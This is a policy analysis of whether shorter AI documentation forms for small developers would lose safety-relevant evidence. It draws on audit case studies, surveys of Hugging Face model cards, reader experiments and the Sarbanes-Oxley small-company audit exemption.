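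Casper and colleagues still count documents as a form of access that auditors need. Documents help auditors design tests, identify likely problems and trace a problem to its source. For example, if a developer records that an unrepresentative group of people rated the training data, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Internal test results let the auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test. Casper and colleagues add that a model card is less informative than comprehensive records of training and testing, which is a reason for caution about short forms.

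They are less favourable to audits that use documents alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes further and argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because only this provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The register entry for Smart Check supports that view, since nobody could have learned the pilot's results by reading the entry more carefully.

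The three audits suggest that data matter more than either side of this argument implies. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records, and the Stanford group needed the links and tags. In Amsterdam, the journalists had the code, the documents and several versions of the model, but these were not enough until the city supplied results from real cases. None of the three findings depended on the advanced white-box techniques that Casper and colleagues describe. Those techniques may matter more for large general-purpose models, where the worry is a hidden ability rather than unequal error rates.

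Giving auditors access to a system could also replace some paperwork for small developers. An authority that suspected a CV-ranking tool of age bias could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and would learn more from the scores than from a paragraph on fairness. The developer would only have to provide a test account. But somebody has to suspect age bias first, and the suspicion may come from a document. If the documents were shortened and auditors got no more access, they would have less evidence.

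Some evidence also disappears unless the developer records it at the time. LAION kept no copies of the images, and by late 2023 almost a third of the links that the Stanford group checked were dead. Anyone given access to the dataset after that could not see the images behind those links.

### How much each failure depended on a field that a short form might drop

For each failure, the table lists the evidence that exposed it and the field that could have warned a reader earlier. The last column is a judgement based on what the 12-item hospital form and the proposed core of 20 to 30 fields tend to keep.

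| Failure | Evidence that exposed it | Field that could have warned readers | Likely fate in a short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm favoured white patients | Scores compared with medical records | Reasons for the target, and results against a second outcome | Target kept, reasons and second outcome dropped |
| LAION-5B contained abuse images | Image checks guided by LAION's tags | How the developer tested its filters | General warning kept, details of testing dropped |
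| Smart Check's first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants | Tests on past applications | Subgroup results | Often dropped |
| Smart Check's retrained version was biased the other way | Tests on live applications | Results of monitoring | Usually dropped |

Of the three failures, the health-care algorithm's depended least on a field that a short form would remove. A full form might well have missed the problem too, because the target was public knowledge and the usual subgroup results would have looked fine. A comparison with a second outcome could have helped, but Annex IV does not explicitly request one.

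For LAION-5B, the loss would be moderate. A short datasheet would probably have kept the warning against production use, which developers ignored anyway. It might have dropped the validation question, and the weak answer to that question was the best clue in the document. The most valuable record was the set of tags, which was part of the dataset, not the datasheet. If a rule had shortened the datasheet but required developers to keep such tags, the Stanford group would have lost very little useful information.

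Smart Check depended most on fields that short forms tend to leave out. Amsterdam would probably have run its bias tests whatever the form required, because the project team knew the city would cancel a biased model. But Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam later suspended its system after journalists found it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. If a form had included a field for subgroup results, Rotterdam's truthful answer would have been "not tested", and an inspector would have known where to start.

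## What developers write in model cards on Hugging Face

Smart Check's register entry shows how one city filled in a short form. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model or dataset, has millions of similar entries. It offers publishers a model card template with sections on training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start using the model.

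The Hugging Face template is short and voluntary, and many of the publishers are individuals or small teams, so their cards are good evidence of what people write on such a form. They are weaker evidence of what developers will write on the European form, which will be compulsory and mostly confidential, with fines for misleading answers. Many of the models are probably experiments that nobody else will use, so a blank card often does no harm.

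### Sections that developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large count of model cards, from October 2022. Of the 74,970 models then on the site, only 32,111 (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study searched the cards for words associated with each section of the template.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
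|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few described its weaknesses. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme and found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Their sorting software leaves some sentences unclassified, so the true share is probably higher. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which would have hidden a failure like the smile detector's.

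After adjustment for model type, the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week while the share with a training section rose by 0.2, widening the gap between them.

Dataset cards had a similar gap. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 had a card with content, and 6,578 had an empty card file. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had content in all five sections of the dataset template, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular datasets' cards, only 2.1% of the words were in the section on social impact, biases and limitations.

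### Newer counts

Hugging Face has since grown about fortyfold. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted 3.03 million models in September 2026 and found that 66% had a card file. They checked only that the file existed, and almost half of such files in the 2023 dataset study were empty.

Hugging Face also hosts 1.46 million applications, and 99.5% of them have a card file, because an application won't run without the settings in that file. This requirement evidently gets publishers to write the file, but they can meet it without mentioning risks.

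*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks in July 2024. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool that converts a model's public information into a standard inventory. The tool found documented limitations for 16.7% of 97,940 models and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. It can miss information that a person would find, which may explain some of the gaps.

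Studies of popular models report much higher figures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword search of the cards for the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models, which anyone can download and modify. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a similar search of 18 popular cards.

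| Source and date of data | Cards or models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | All 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | 450,000 cards | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Documented limitations | 16.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | 100 most downloaded | Limitations section | 39% |
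| *Learning From the Best*, 2026 | 18 popular cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 | 500 most downloaded | Safety-related words | 75.2% |

The proportion is roughly one card in six or seven in all three broad samples, despite the site's growth. The popular cards may have improved since 2022, but the newer checks are also easier to pass because a single safety-related word can be enough.

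Even well-regarded cards omit some subjects. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models then trending on the site. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or test results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, the kind of information that exposed Smart Check's second failure.

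### Filled fields that carry no information

Most of the risk text in model cards is copied. About 64,000 of the cards that Rao and colleagues examined mentioned risks, and 96% of those used text identical to that on one of 2,672 cards, so only about one card in 170 on the whole site had original risk text.

A publisher who uploads a compressed version of someone else's model can reasonably copy the original warnings, which probably still apply. But if the publisher has retrained the model on medical records, those warnings don't describe how it now behaves with patients.

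A field in a model card is informative about a fault only if the developer's answer depends on whether the model has that fault. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious bias, and that 90% of cards warn of possible bias whether or not the model is biased. A reader who sees the warning should still put the chance of serious bias at 10%. If the cards instead gave error rates by group, and these looked bad for 80% of the seriously biased models and 10% of the others, bad error rates should raise the reader's estimate to 47%.

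Many warnings on Hugging Face model cards are uninformative. In 2022, 89% of the limitations sections on the 100 most popular cards included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production use. Chae and colleagues criticize cards that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million model cards mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. The low number is less worrying because many of the models probably have no duties under the Act. But 81% of the mentions were statements of compliance or responsibility. These were often a sentence or two long and tended to describe who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied.

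Copied warnings raise the completion rate (f) but not the share of answers that are true and specific (t). A short form without a risk section would therefore lose little of what most cards on the site contain, but it would lose the few thousand original texts, which are the most likely to describe a real fault. A narrower question, such as which tests the developer ran and which the model failed, would be harder to answer with copied text.

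### How completeness scores weight safety fields

Several projects now score documents for completeness. A developer with limited time could use such a score to decide what to write first, so the weight it gives safety fields matters.

*AI Transparency Atlas*, the study that proposed a core of 20 to 30 fields, gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and critical risks such as cyberattacks. Three language models grade each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides, which is stricter than checking whether a field is blank. Across 50 models, the most points were lost on tests for deceptive behaviour. That item is worth four points per model, and the models lost 148 of a possible 200.

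The scoring weights suit chatbots better than the systems a small European firm might sell. Fairness and bias results are worth only three points, and monitoring after release is not scored. A model card for a CV-ranking tool could omit both and still score 97 out of 100.

The tool that Erfan and colleagues used is far more lenient. It gives 20 points for basic fields that it always fills in, and most of another 20 for details such as the model's name and version. The model card counts for only 30 of the 100 points. The average score was 54, even though the model card part was on average only 19.5% complete, and the worst-documented model scored 46.6.

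A third approach weights each field by its popularity. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists 217 fields drawn from 240 widely used projects, and weights each field by the share of those projects that report it. For example, if 120 projects name their training data and six explain how to report incidents, those fields have weights of 0.5 and 0.025.

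The fields fall into eight modules, and a module passes when the developer has filled in enough weight:

**pass mark = module's total weight × average of (its share of all reported entries, its share of all fields)**

In the paper's worked example, the module's total weight is 2.4 and the two shares are 18% and 14%, so the module passes at their average, 16% of its weight, or 0.384. Each set of shares adds up to 100% across the eight modules, so the average pass mark is one eighth of a module's weight. A developer could pass every module and still leave out nearly all the fields that other developers neglect.

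Yang and colleagues say that the weights do not measure importance, but they advise developers to fill in the fields with the highest weights first and leave low-weight fields for later. Their own survey found low coverage of incident reporting, misuse and uncertainty. Choosing fields by popularity preserves existing gaps like these, and the 12-item hospital form had the same weakness.

### The time it takes to write a card

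An argument that small developers need shorter forms because documentation takes too long should consider how long a card takes to write. Liang and colleagues recorded the time it took a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research to write cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes on average and was about 600 words long.

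At the European Commission's rate of €40 an hour, a model card costs about €27 to write. In the 50 hours per system that the Commission hopes to save small mid-cap companies, an employee could write 75 cards, or about 45,000 words. An Annex IV file is more demanding than a model card, but typing is probably not most of its cost.

The 40 minutes did not include any testing. The employee had not built the models and could report only what others had already found. If a company has tested its CV tool on older applicants, it can add the results to a form in minutes, so deleting the field saves almost nothing. Deleting it may save days of work if the company hasn't run the test, but the safety loss then includes the missing test as well as the missing paragraph.

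The evidence that good cards also attract users is mixed. Downloads of the 16 models in the employee's second batch rose by 29% in three weeks, while those of comparison models did not change significantly. The 26 models in the first batch showed no gain over the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving reduced downloads of the first batch, but the second went up only a week later, and its three weeks also included the holiday.

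### Whether shorter forms get fuller answers

Puhlfürß and colleagues make the usual argument for brevity, that developers will accept a simple framework more easily, but add that such a framework may neglect important details. Both claims are assumptions, and none of the Hugging Face studies tested them by varying the length of a form.

The nearest comparison is in the 2023 study of dataset cards, in which Yang and colleagues compared Hugging Face with GitHub, a code-sharing site with no standard template for datasets.

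| Section | GitHub, no template | Hugging Face, template |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 62% | 46% |
| Additional information (licence, citation) | 62% | 58% |
| Structure | 9% | 34% |
| Creation | 8% | 15% |
| Limitations, biases and social impact | 2% | 8% |

Publishers seem to describe a dataset and name its licence without being asked. They were more likely to cover the other three subjects on Hugging Face, where the template has fields for them. This suggests that deleting a field would lead fewer developers to mention its subject, especially if the subject is limitations. But the template may not be the cause, because the two sites have different users and the GitHub sample came from research papers.

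The 8% figure is also hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, in which 29% of cards follow the template. The paper counts a card as following the template only if all five sections have content, so at least 29% of cards should have the limitations section. The 8% figure does have some outside support. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a later study by Kapitsaki in which 6.8% of 11,682 popular dataset cards had a section on bias and limitations.

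Developers apparently fill in the sections that are easy or already done for them, which suggests that length is not the main obstacle. With the same short template, 74% of the model cards in 2022 had a training section, but only 17% had a limitations section. Hugging Face's user research found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. Environmental impact sections were rare, and model-building software had generated about 85% of them. Shortening a template by removing easy questions might therefore do little to get the hard ones answered.

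A document can also become shorter without losing any fields. When Yang and colleagues fitted seven existing documents into their 217-field framework and kept every fact, the prose became about 38% shorter. Word count is a crude measure of effort, but the result suggests template designers could start by cutting repetition.

In the invented example at the start, completion had to rise sharply before a short form matched a long one. No evidence from Hugging Face suggests that shortening a form would by itself raise completion of safety fields that much, but the evidence is too indirect to rule this out, particularly for a compulsory form.

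### Small developers and unpopular models

Popular models have fuller cards, and large companies make many popular models. None of these studies separates a developer's size from its models' popularity, so they don't show that small developers document their work badly.

Some studies compare types of developer. On the doubtful adherence measure, dataset cards from companies scored 34%, those from individual engineers and industry scientists 25%, and those from individual academics 16%, but the company category does not separate small firms from large ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports scores of about 80% for several leading labs and 40–65% for smaller providers. It does not define "smaller", and it gathers evidence through web searches, which probably find more about famous models.

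Chae and colleagues found that the number of governance-related words in a model card depended more on who developed the model than on how popular it was. Among their 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that number. All 500 were popular, so this does not contradict the large gap between popular and obscure models. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Alibaba is a huge company, so a developer's size does not guarantee a thorough card.

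Popularity and documentation could also be linked because good cards attract downloads. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording each developer's headcount and comparing little-used models from large companies with popular models from small ones.

Hugging Face could test the effect of template length more directly by randomly giving new publishers a long or short template. The comparison should count only specific, original answers about a model's limits. Otherwise, the short template could look better only because more people had pasted in the same warning.

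## Experiments on whether documents help readers notice problems

The cards on Hugging Face show what developers write, but not whether readers recognise a problem and act on it (r). A few experiments have measured something close to this. No published experiment appears to have used working regulators as readers, or removed fields from a form to see what readers then missed.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

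Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, watched 23 machine learning engineers work on an unfamiliar problem. A chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and then to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received 171 photographs of faces and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, while thinking aloud.

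Boyd planted four ethical problems. The first was that about 89% of the photographs showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed men, so a model trained on them would probably work less well for everyone else. The other three were the privacy of the people photographed, the privacy of shoppers, and punishing people for crimes they had not yet committed.

Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication. It did not mention the other two problems.

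Boyd recorded when each engineer first mentioned an ethical problem. After the session she asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the engineer had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of a problem | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| After indirect questions | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
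| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one engineer who never mentioned a problem had not read the datasheet. The result favours datasheets, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven engineers were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The other three were looking at the photographs or the task description, which everyone had.

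The datasheet described the bias in the photographs, but only five of the 11 engineers who had it raised the problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet.

All 12 engineers without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview. They evidently knew enough to notice one, so the datasheet seems mostly to have helped the engineers who had it think of problems sooner. Inspectors look for problems as part of their job, so they may need less prompting from a document than engineers do, but they would still need it for facts, such as who is in the photographs.

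The study's timing could also have affected the results. Boyd held the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. This would have affected both groups, but it may have raised the number who noticed a problem without help.

### Passages that engineers reacted to

Engineers raised new problems six times while reading the datasheet. Two did so at an answer about confidentiality, which said that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to the photographs being used. Another read the phrase "basic demographic representativeness", in a passage on how the images were sampled, and brought up the trouble image models have with skin tones.

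Boyd attributed three of the six reactions to technical text, such as the description of how the data was selected. A form that kept a short section on ethics but cut the technical description might therefore lose some of the warnings, though six reactions are too few to estimate how many.

One engineer read most of the datasheet impatiently, saying of one passage, "I don't think I care." The engineer then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effects on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The engineer would probably not have reacted this way if the answer had been left blank or the form had not included the question.

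Engineers who noticed a problem responded to it differently. The four who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing more about where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it. But another engineer with a datasheet thought wrongly identifying an innocent shopper mattered less than missing a thief. Two inspectors could similarly read the same error rates and reach opposite decisions.

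### Preferring a document and judging better with it

Boyd compared having a document with having none. Rao and colleagues, who also surveyed the risk sections on Hugging Face, compared the risk text from an ordinary model card with a structured report listing risks, the uses they affect and possible remedies. Their software, RiskRAG, used a language model to write the report from the cards of similar models and records of past AI incidents.

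In the first study, 50 developers read both kinds of document, each for a different model, and wrote emails asking a manager to approve the model for use in hiring. Seventy-four percent preferred the structured report. The developers rated it 4.5 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary card. They did not rate it significantly higher for ease of understanding or relevance to the task. These are all opinions about the documents, and the study did not score the emails.

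The second study came closer to measuring judgement. Thirty-eight developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for captioning photographs or subtitling broadcasts. They made a first choice from short descriptions, then read the risk documents and an account of a past incident, and chose again. Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and rating the argument.

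| Group | Preferred the structured report | Explanations significantly better with it | Changed their choice (structured report / ordinary card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 58% | Yes | 82% / 76% |
| Designers | 63% | Yes | 70% / 62% |

Seventy percent of media professionals preferred the structured report, but it did not significantly improve their explanations. A regulator who chose a format based on readers' preferences could therefore easily choose one that did not help them.

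The differences in changed choices amount to only about two developers and three designers. Rao and colleagues also paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so there was no correct choice, and we can't tell whether the people who switched chose better. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either document. Their confidence fell further with the structured report, but the extra drop could easily be due to chance.

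The better explanations are also hard to interpret. The structured report listed risks and remedies, and readers earned credit for mentioning risks and remedies, so some may have copied the list without understanding it. The listed risks did not come from tests of the model in question, and the scoring did not measure whether a reader could tell a serious risk from one that hardly applied.

### A short card against a full report

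Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of document length in *Impact Assessment Card*. They designed a one-page card describing an AI system's uses, data, accuracy, benefits, risks and remedies, and compared it with a more detailed report on the same subjects. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public.

Each person used the card for one system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in a car park. After reading, the participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

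| Readers | Email score (report / card) | Arguments per email (report / card) | Minutes to read and write (report / card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.2 / 3.5 | 2.6 / 3.5 | 7.7 / 6.1 |
| Compliance experts | 2.3 / 3.6 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 9.9 / 7.4 |
| Public | 1.9 / 2.9 | 1.6 / 2.3 | 6.6 / 5.4 |

The card did better on every measure, and the gain in email scores is far too large to be due to chance. This result is the best evidence that a shorter document can help readers, including professionals.

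But with the card, the compliance experts' scores rose by more than half, while their emails contained only about 10% more arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring gave high marks to emails that made a clear recommendation and covered risks, data, benefits and remedies. Those are also the card's main sections, so a reader who followed the card in order would have had a good outline for the email. The card also used tables, grids and colour where the report used prose, and its layout may have helped more than its length.

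Bogucka and colleagues did not plant a fault in either system, and participants could recommend or reject either one without being wrong. The experiment therefore measured how well people argued from a document, not whether they would have caught a dangerous failure. The card covered the same subjects as the report, so the result also does not support dropping subjects from a form.

Some participants worried about what the card left out. One developer thought that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a more thorough analysis. A member of the public complained that the report was full of irrelevant information, such as the datasets used to train the models. But the training data were the source of the problem for both LAION-5B and the photographs in Boyd's study, so what readers call irrelevant is a poor guide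 to what a form can omit.

### Legal experts reading technical documentation

None of these studies used the kind of technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Real examples are rarely public, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts for fictional high-risk systems.

The model generated fictional systems for eight uses, such as traffic safety, hiring and marking students' work. For each system and each of five legal requirements, it then wrote instructions on whether and how the system should break the requirement. It used those instructions to write an excerpt. Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

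Six people with legal training, ranging from a law student to qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts. Each excerpt went to three of them, who rated the chance that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

The readers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Excluding one consistently harsh reader and one consistently lenient reader raises the figure to 0.79. One excerpt on risk management got a 1 from one reader and a 5 from the other two. Whether a document exposes a failure can therefore depend on who reads it.

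The published scores also give a rough idea of how many breaches the readers missed. The readers gave 360 scores, including 240 for the 80 excerpts steered towards a breach. They judged compliance likely (4 or 5) 154 times, and at most 120 of those scores were for the 40 excerpts steered towards compliance. So they judged compliance likely in at least 34 of the 240 scores (14%) for excerpts that were supposed to contain a breach. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the language model may have made the breach too subtle or left it out.

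In one example, a fictional traffic system had learned mostly from wealthy central districts. The excerpt stated that the outer neighbourhoods had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the system underrated the risk there by 17%. The three readers gave it 2, 3 and 3. A developer could have summarised the same facts as "data from 25 urban districts, with geographic bias assessed and mitigated", which would have been true but would have given a reader little reason to object.

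The fictional developer was also unusually candid. Real developers may not know about such a bias or may not admit it, so the benchmark mainly tests readers on documents that already contain the evidence.

The table lists the weaknesses that readers mentioned most often in their comments. A language model summarised the comments, so the list is approximate. The right-hand column is a judgement about what a short form would have to ask for.

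| Requirement | Common weakness | Detail needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No continuing process, and little attention to vulnerable groups | Who reviews the risks, when, and for which groups |
| Data | Known gaps and biases left uncorrected | Share of the data from each group or area, and results after correction |
| Logging | No record of the system's intermediate steps | List of what the system records |
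| Human oversight | No stop button or clear information on risks | Controls available to the person in charge |
| Accuracy and security | No continuing checks or technical fallback | What happens when performance drops |

Many of these weaknesses involve things the document did not describe. When a developer has to describe human oversight in detail and never mentions a way to stop the system, an expert can infer that there probably isn't one. An expert can infer almost nothing from the same omission in a two-sentence summary, because the developer may have run out of room. A short form could avoid this problem by including a direct question about whether and how a person can stop the system.

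### Whether long documents hide what matters

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that overlong disclosures overwhelm their readers, and the experiments partly support them. Three engineers in Boyd's experiment opened the datasheet, exclaimed at its length and turned to something else. All three came back to it when they had questions about the data. The length delayed their reading but did not prevent it, perhaps because they needed the answers for a task.

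Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one. The short card also made them trust the AI slightly less, which may not be a drawback in a safety document.

Most of this evidence concerns quick reading. The compliance experts in Bogucka and colleagues' study were paid around $12 an hour and spent about ten minutes reading the full report and writing an email. Marino and colleagues expected their readers to spend about 20 minutes on a single excerpt covering one requirement. At that rate, five requirements for one system would take 100 minutes, not counting the rest of the Annex IV file. An official with hundreds of files and little time may read more like the online participants, while a notified body that charges for a certificate can take the time to read like the lawyers.

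A long document can also come with a short summary. Bogucka and colleagues' card was designed to carry a code linking to the full report. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues similarly argue that designers of model cards and "nutrition labels" for health AI should link them to more detailed information and improve them through user testing. A linked summary would help a reader who has only ten minutes, but it would not save a small developer any work, since someone still has to write the full document. Information overload is therefore a good reason to add a summary, but a weaker reason to let developers write less.

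Language models may further weaken the argument that long documents overload readers, because they can read long files cheaply. Marino and colleagues asked ten models to rate the same 120 excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' median score on 60% of them and came within one point on 94%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. An authority could use a model to pick out the passages an inspector should read first.

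One reason for caution is that a language model wrote the excerpts, and real files from small firms may be messier. Some models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts more favourably than the experts did and only 2% less favourably. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall. Marino and colleagues add that developers could learn to word their documents to satisfy the model. Models also cannot find test results that are missing because a short form had no question about them.

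### How to test the length of a form

A direct test would give readers descriptions of the same AI systems on different forms. Researchers would take perhaps a dozen realistic systems from small firms and plant one serious fault in most of them, such as a CV tool that rejects older applicants. A few would have no fault, so that readers could not do well by objecting to everything.

Each system would need three versions of its file: the full Annex IV documentation, a version that keeps every heading but limits each answer to two sentences, and a version that drops some headings. Comparing the two short versions would show whether more warnings disappear when developers summarise or when the form leaves a subject out.

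The readers should be people from notified bodies and market surveillance authorities who will review this kind of documentation. Each reader would see a given system only once, documented on a randomly chosen form. The main result would be the share of planted faults that readers identified and would act on, for example by demanding a test or refusing a certificate. Researchers should record the faults and their severity beforehand, and scorers should not know which form each reader had.

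The experiment would have to be much larger than Boyd's. Suppose readers caught 60% of the faults with the full form and 45% with a short one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 readings of faulty systems with each form. If each reader assessed six faulty systems, two with each of three forms, the experiment would need about 85 readers. Finding them would be hard. Marino and colleagues accepted people with general legal training because so few experts in the AI Act were willing and able to do long marking tasks. Authorities could help supply readers by making the exercise part of their inspectors' training.

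A pilot could start sooner and cost little, because Marino and colleagues have published their excerpts, scores and software. Anyone could shorten the 120 excerpts and test whether language models still detect the same breaches. This would show how much evidence remains after shortening, but only an experiment with people can measure how much a tired inspector gains from having less to read.

The full experiment should also include the people who write the documents. Researchers could give small firms a system with a known fault, ask them to complete either a long or a short form, and count how many revealing fields each firm filled in and how many answers were true and specific. Inspectors would then read the same files. Because all four factors would describe the same documents and readers, researchers could multiply them to compare the forms.

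## When small US companies were excused an outside check of their controls

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI documentation, but researchers have estimated what similar relief cost in American accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to make company accounts more reliable. It later excused smaller listed companies from having an outside auditor check their internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second employee approve large payments.

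### What section 404 requires

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the two relevant sections of the Act. Under section 404(a), managers assess their company's controls every year and state whether those controls are effective. Under section 404(b), the company's auditor tests the controls and reports on the managers' assessment. Managers cannot call the controls effective if the controls have a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts going undetected.

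Every listed company must meet the first requirement. Whether a company must also meet the second depends mainly on its revenue and its public float, the market value of the shares that public investors hold.

| Public float | Annual revenue | Managers' report | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | Any | Yes | No |
| $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Yes | No (since 2020) |
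| $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| $700 million or more | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Any, for up to five years after listing | Under $1.235 billion | Yes | No |

GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the outside check. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies pay proportionately more for the check than large ones, but they add that this does not prove the cost exceeds the benefit. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, studied mid-sized companies and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011).

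### The estimated cost of the exemption

A company that hides a weakness in its controls reports the same thing as a company without one, so Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, had to estimate how many exempt companies were misreporting. They used companies whose auditors did check the controls to learn which characteristics go with weak controls, then looked for exempt companies that had those characteristics but reported no weakness.

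Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of audited companies with repeated losses and late filings have weak controls. If only 20% of similar exempt companies report weak controls, then about 10% of the exempt companies have probably missed or hidden theirs. To estimate how many of these an auditor would have caught, the researchers looked at how companies' reports changed once the companies outgrew the exemption.

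*Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2018) concluded that 9.3% of the exempt companies reporting effective controls actually had ineffective ones. An auditor's check would have lowered that figure to 5.8%, removing a little over a third of the misreporting. Nobody inspected the suspected companies, so both figures depend on the warning signs meaning the same thing in very small companies as in larger ones.

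The exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, or about $73,000 for each of the 5,302 exempt companies sampled. But Ge and colleagues estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower because companies did not fix weaknesses they had not disclosed. They also estimated that the missing disclosures delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

The two costs add up to more than four times the savings, but they are different kinds of cost. The share prices would have fallen anyway, and while the fall was delayed, investors who sold gained at the expense of those who bought. The $719 million is a better measure of what the economy lost. It is still almost twice the savings, and the two would be equal only if the true loss were 46% lower than estimated. The savings are probably underestimated, since they leave out the time employees would have spent with auditors.

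Ge and colleagues also point out that shareholders of every exempt company benefited from lower fees, while the costs fell on shareholders of the few companies that misreported.

### Studies that found smaller losses

In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with a larger public float but revenue under $100 million. Many were biotechnology firms that had raised a lot of money and had nothing to sell yet. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) forecast how the newly exempt companies would eventually change:

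| Outcome | Forecast increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Companies with ineffective controls | 15 |
| Companies wrongly reporting effective controls | 3.5 |
| Companies later restating a given year's accounts | 2 |
| Companies later making a material restatement | 0.5 |
| Companies linked to alleged reporting fraud in a given year | 0.05 |

A restatement is a published correction of earlier accounts, and it is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. The SEC estimated the lost market value at about $5,000 per company per year from the extra material restatements and $17,500 from the extra fraud. The total is roughly a tenth of the $219,000 rise in fees that GAO later measured, although in a different group of companies.

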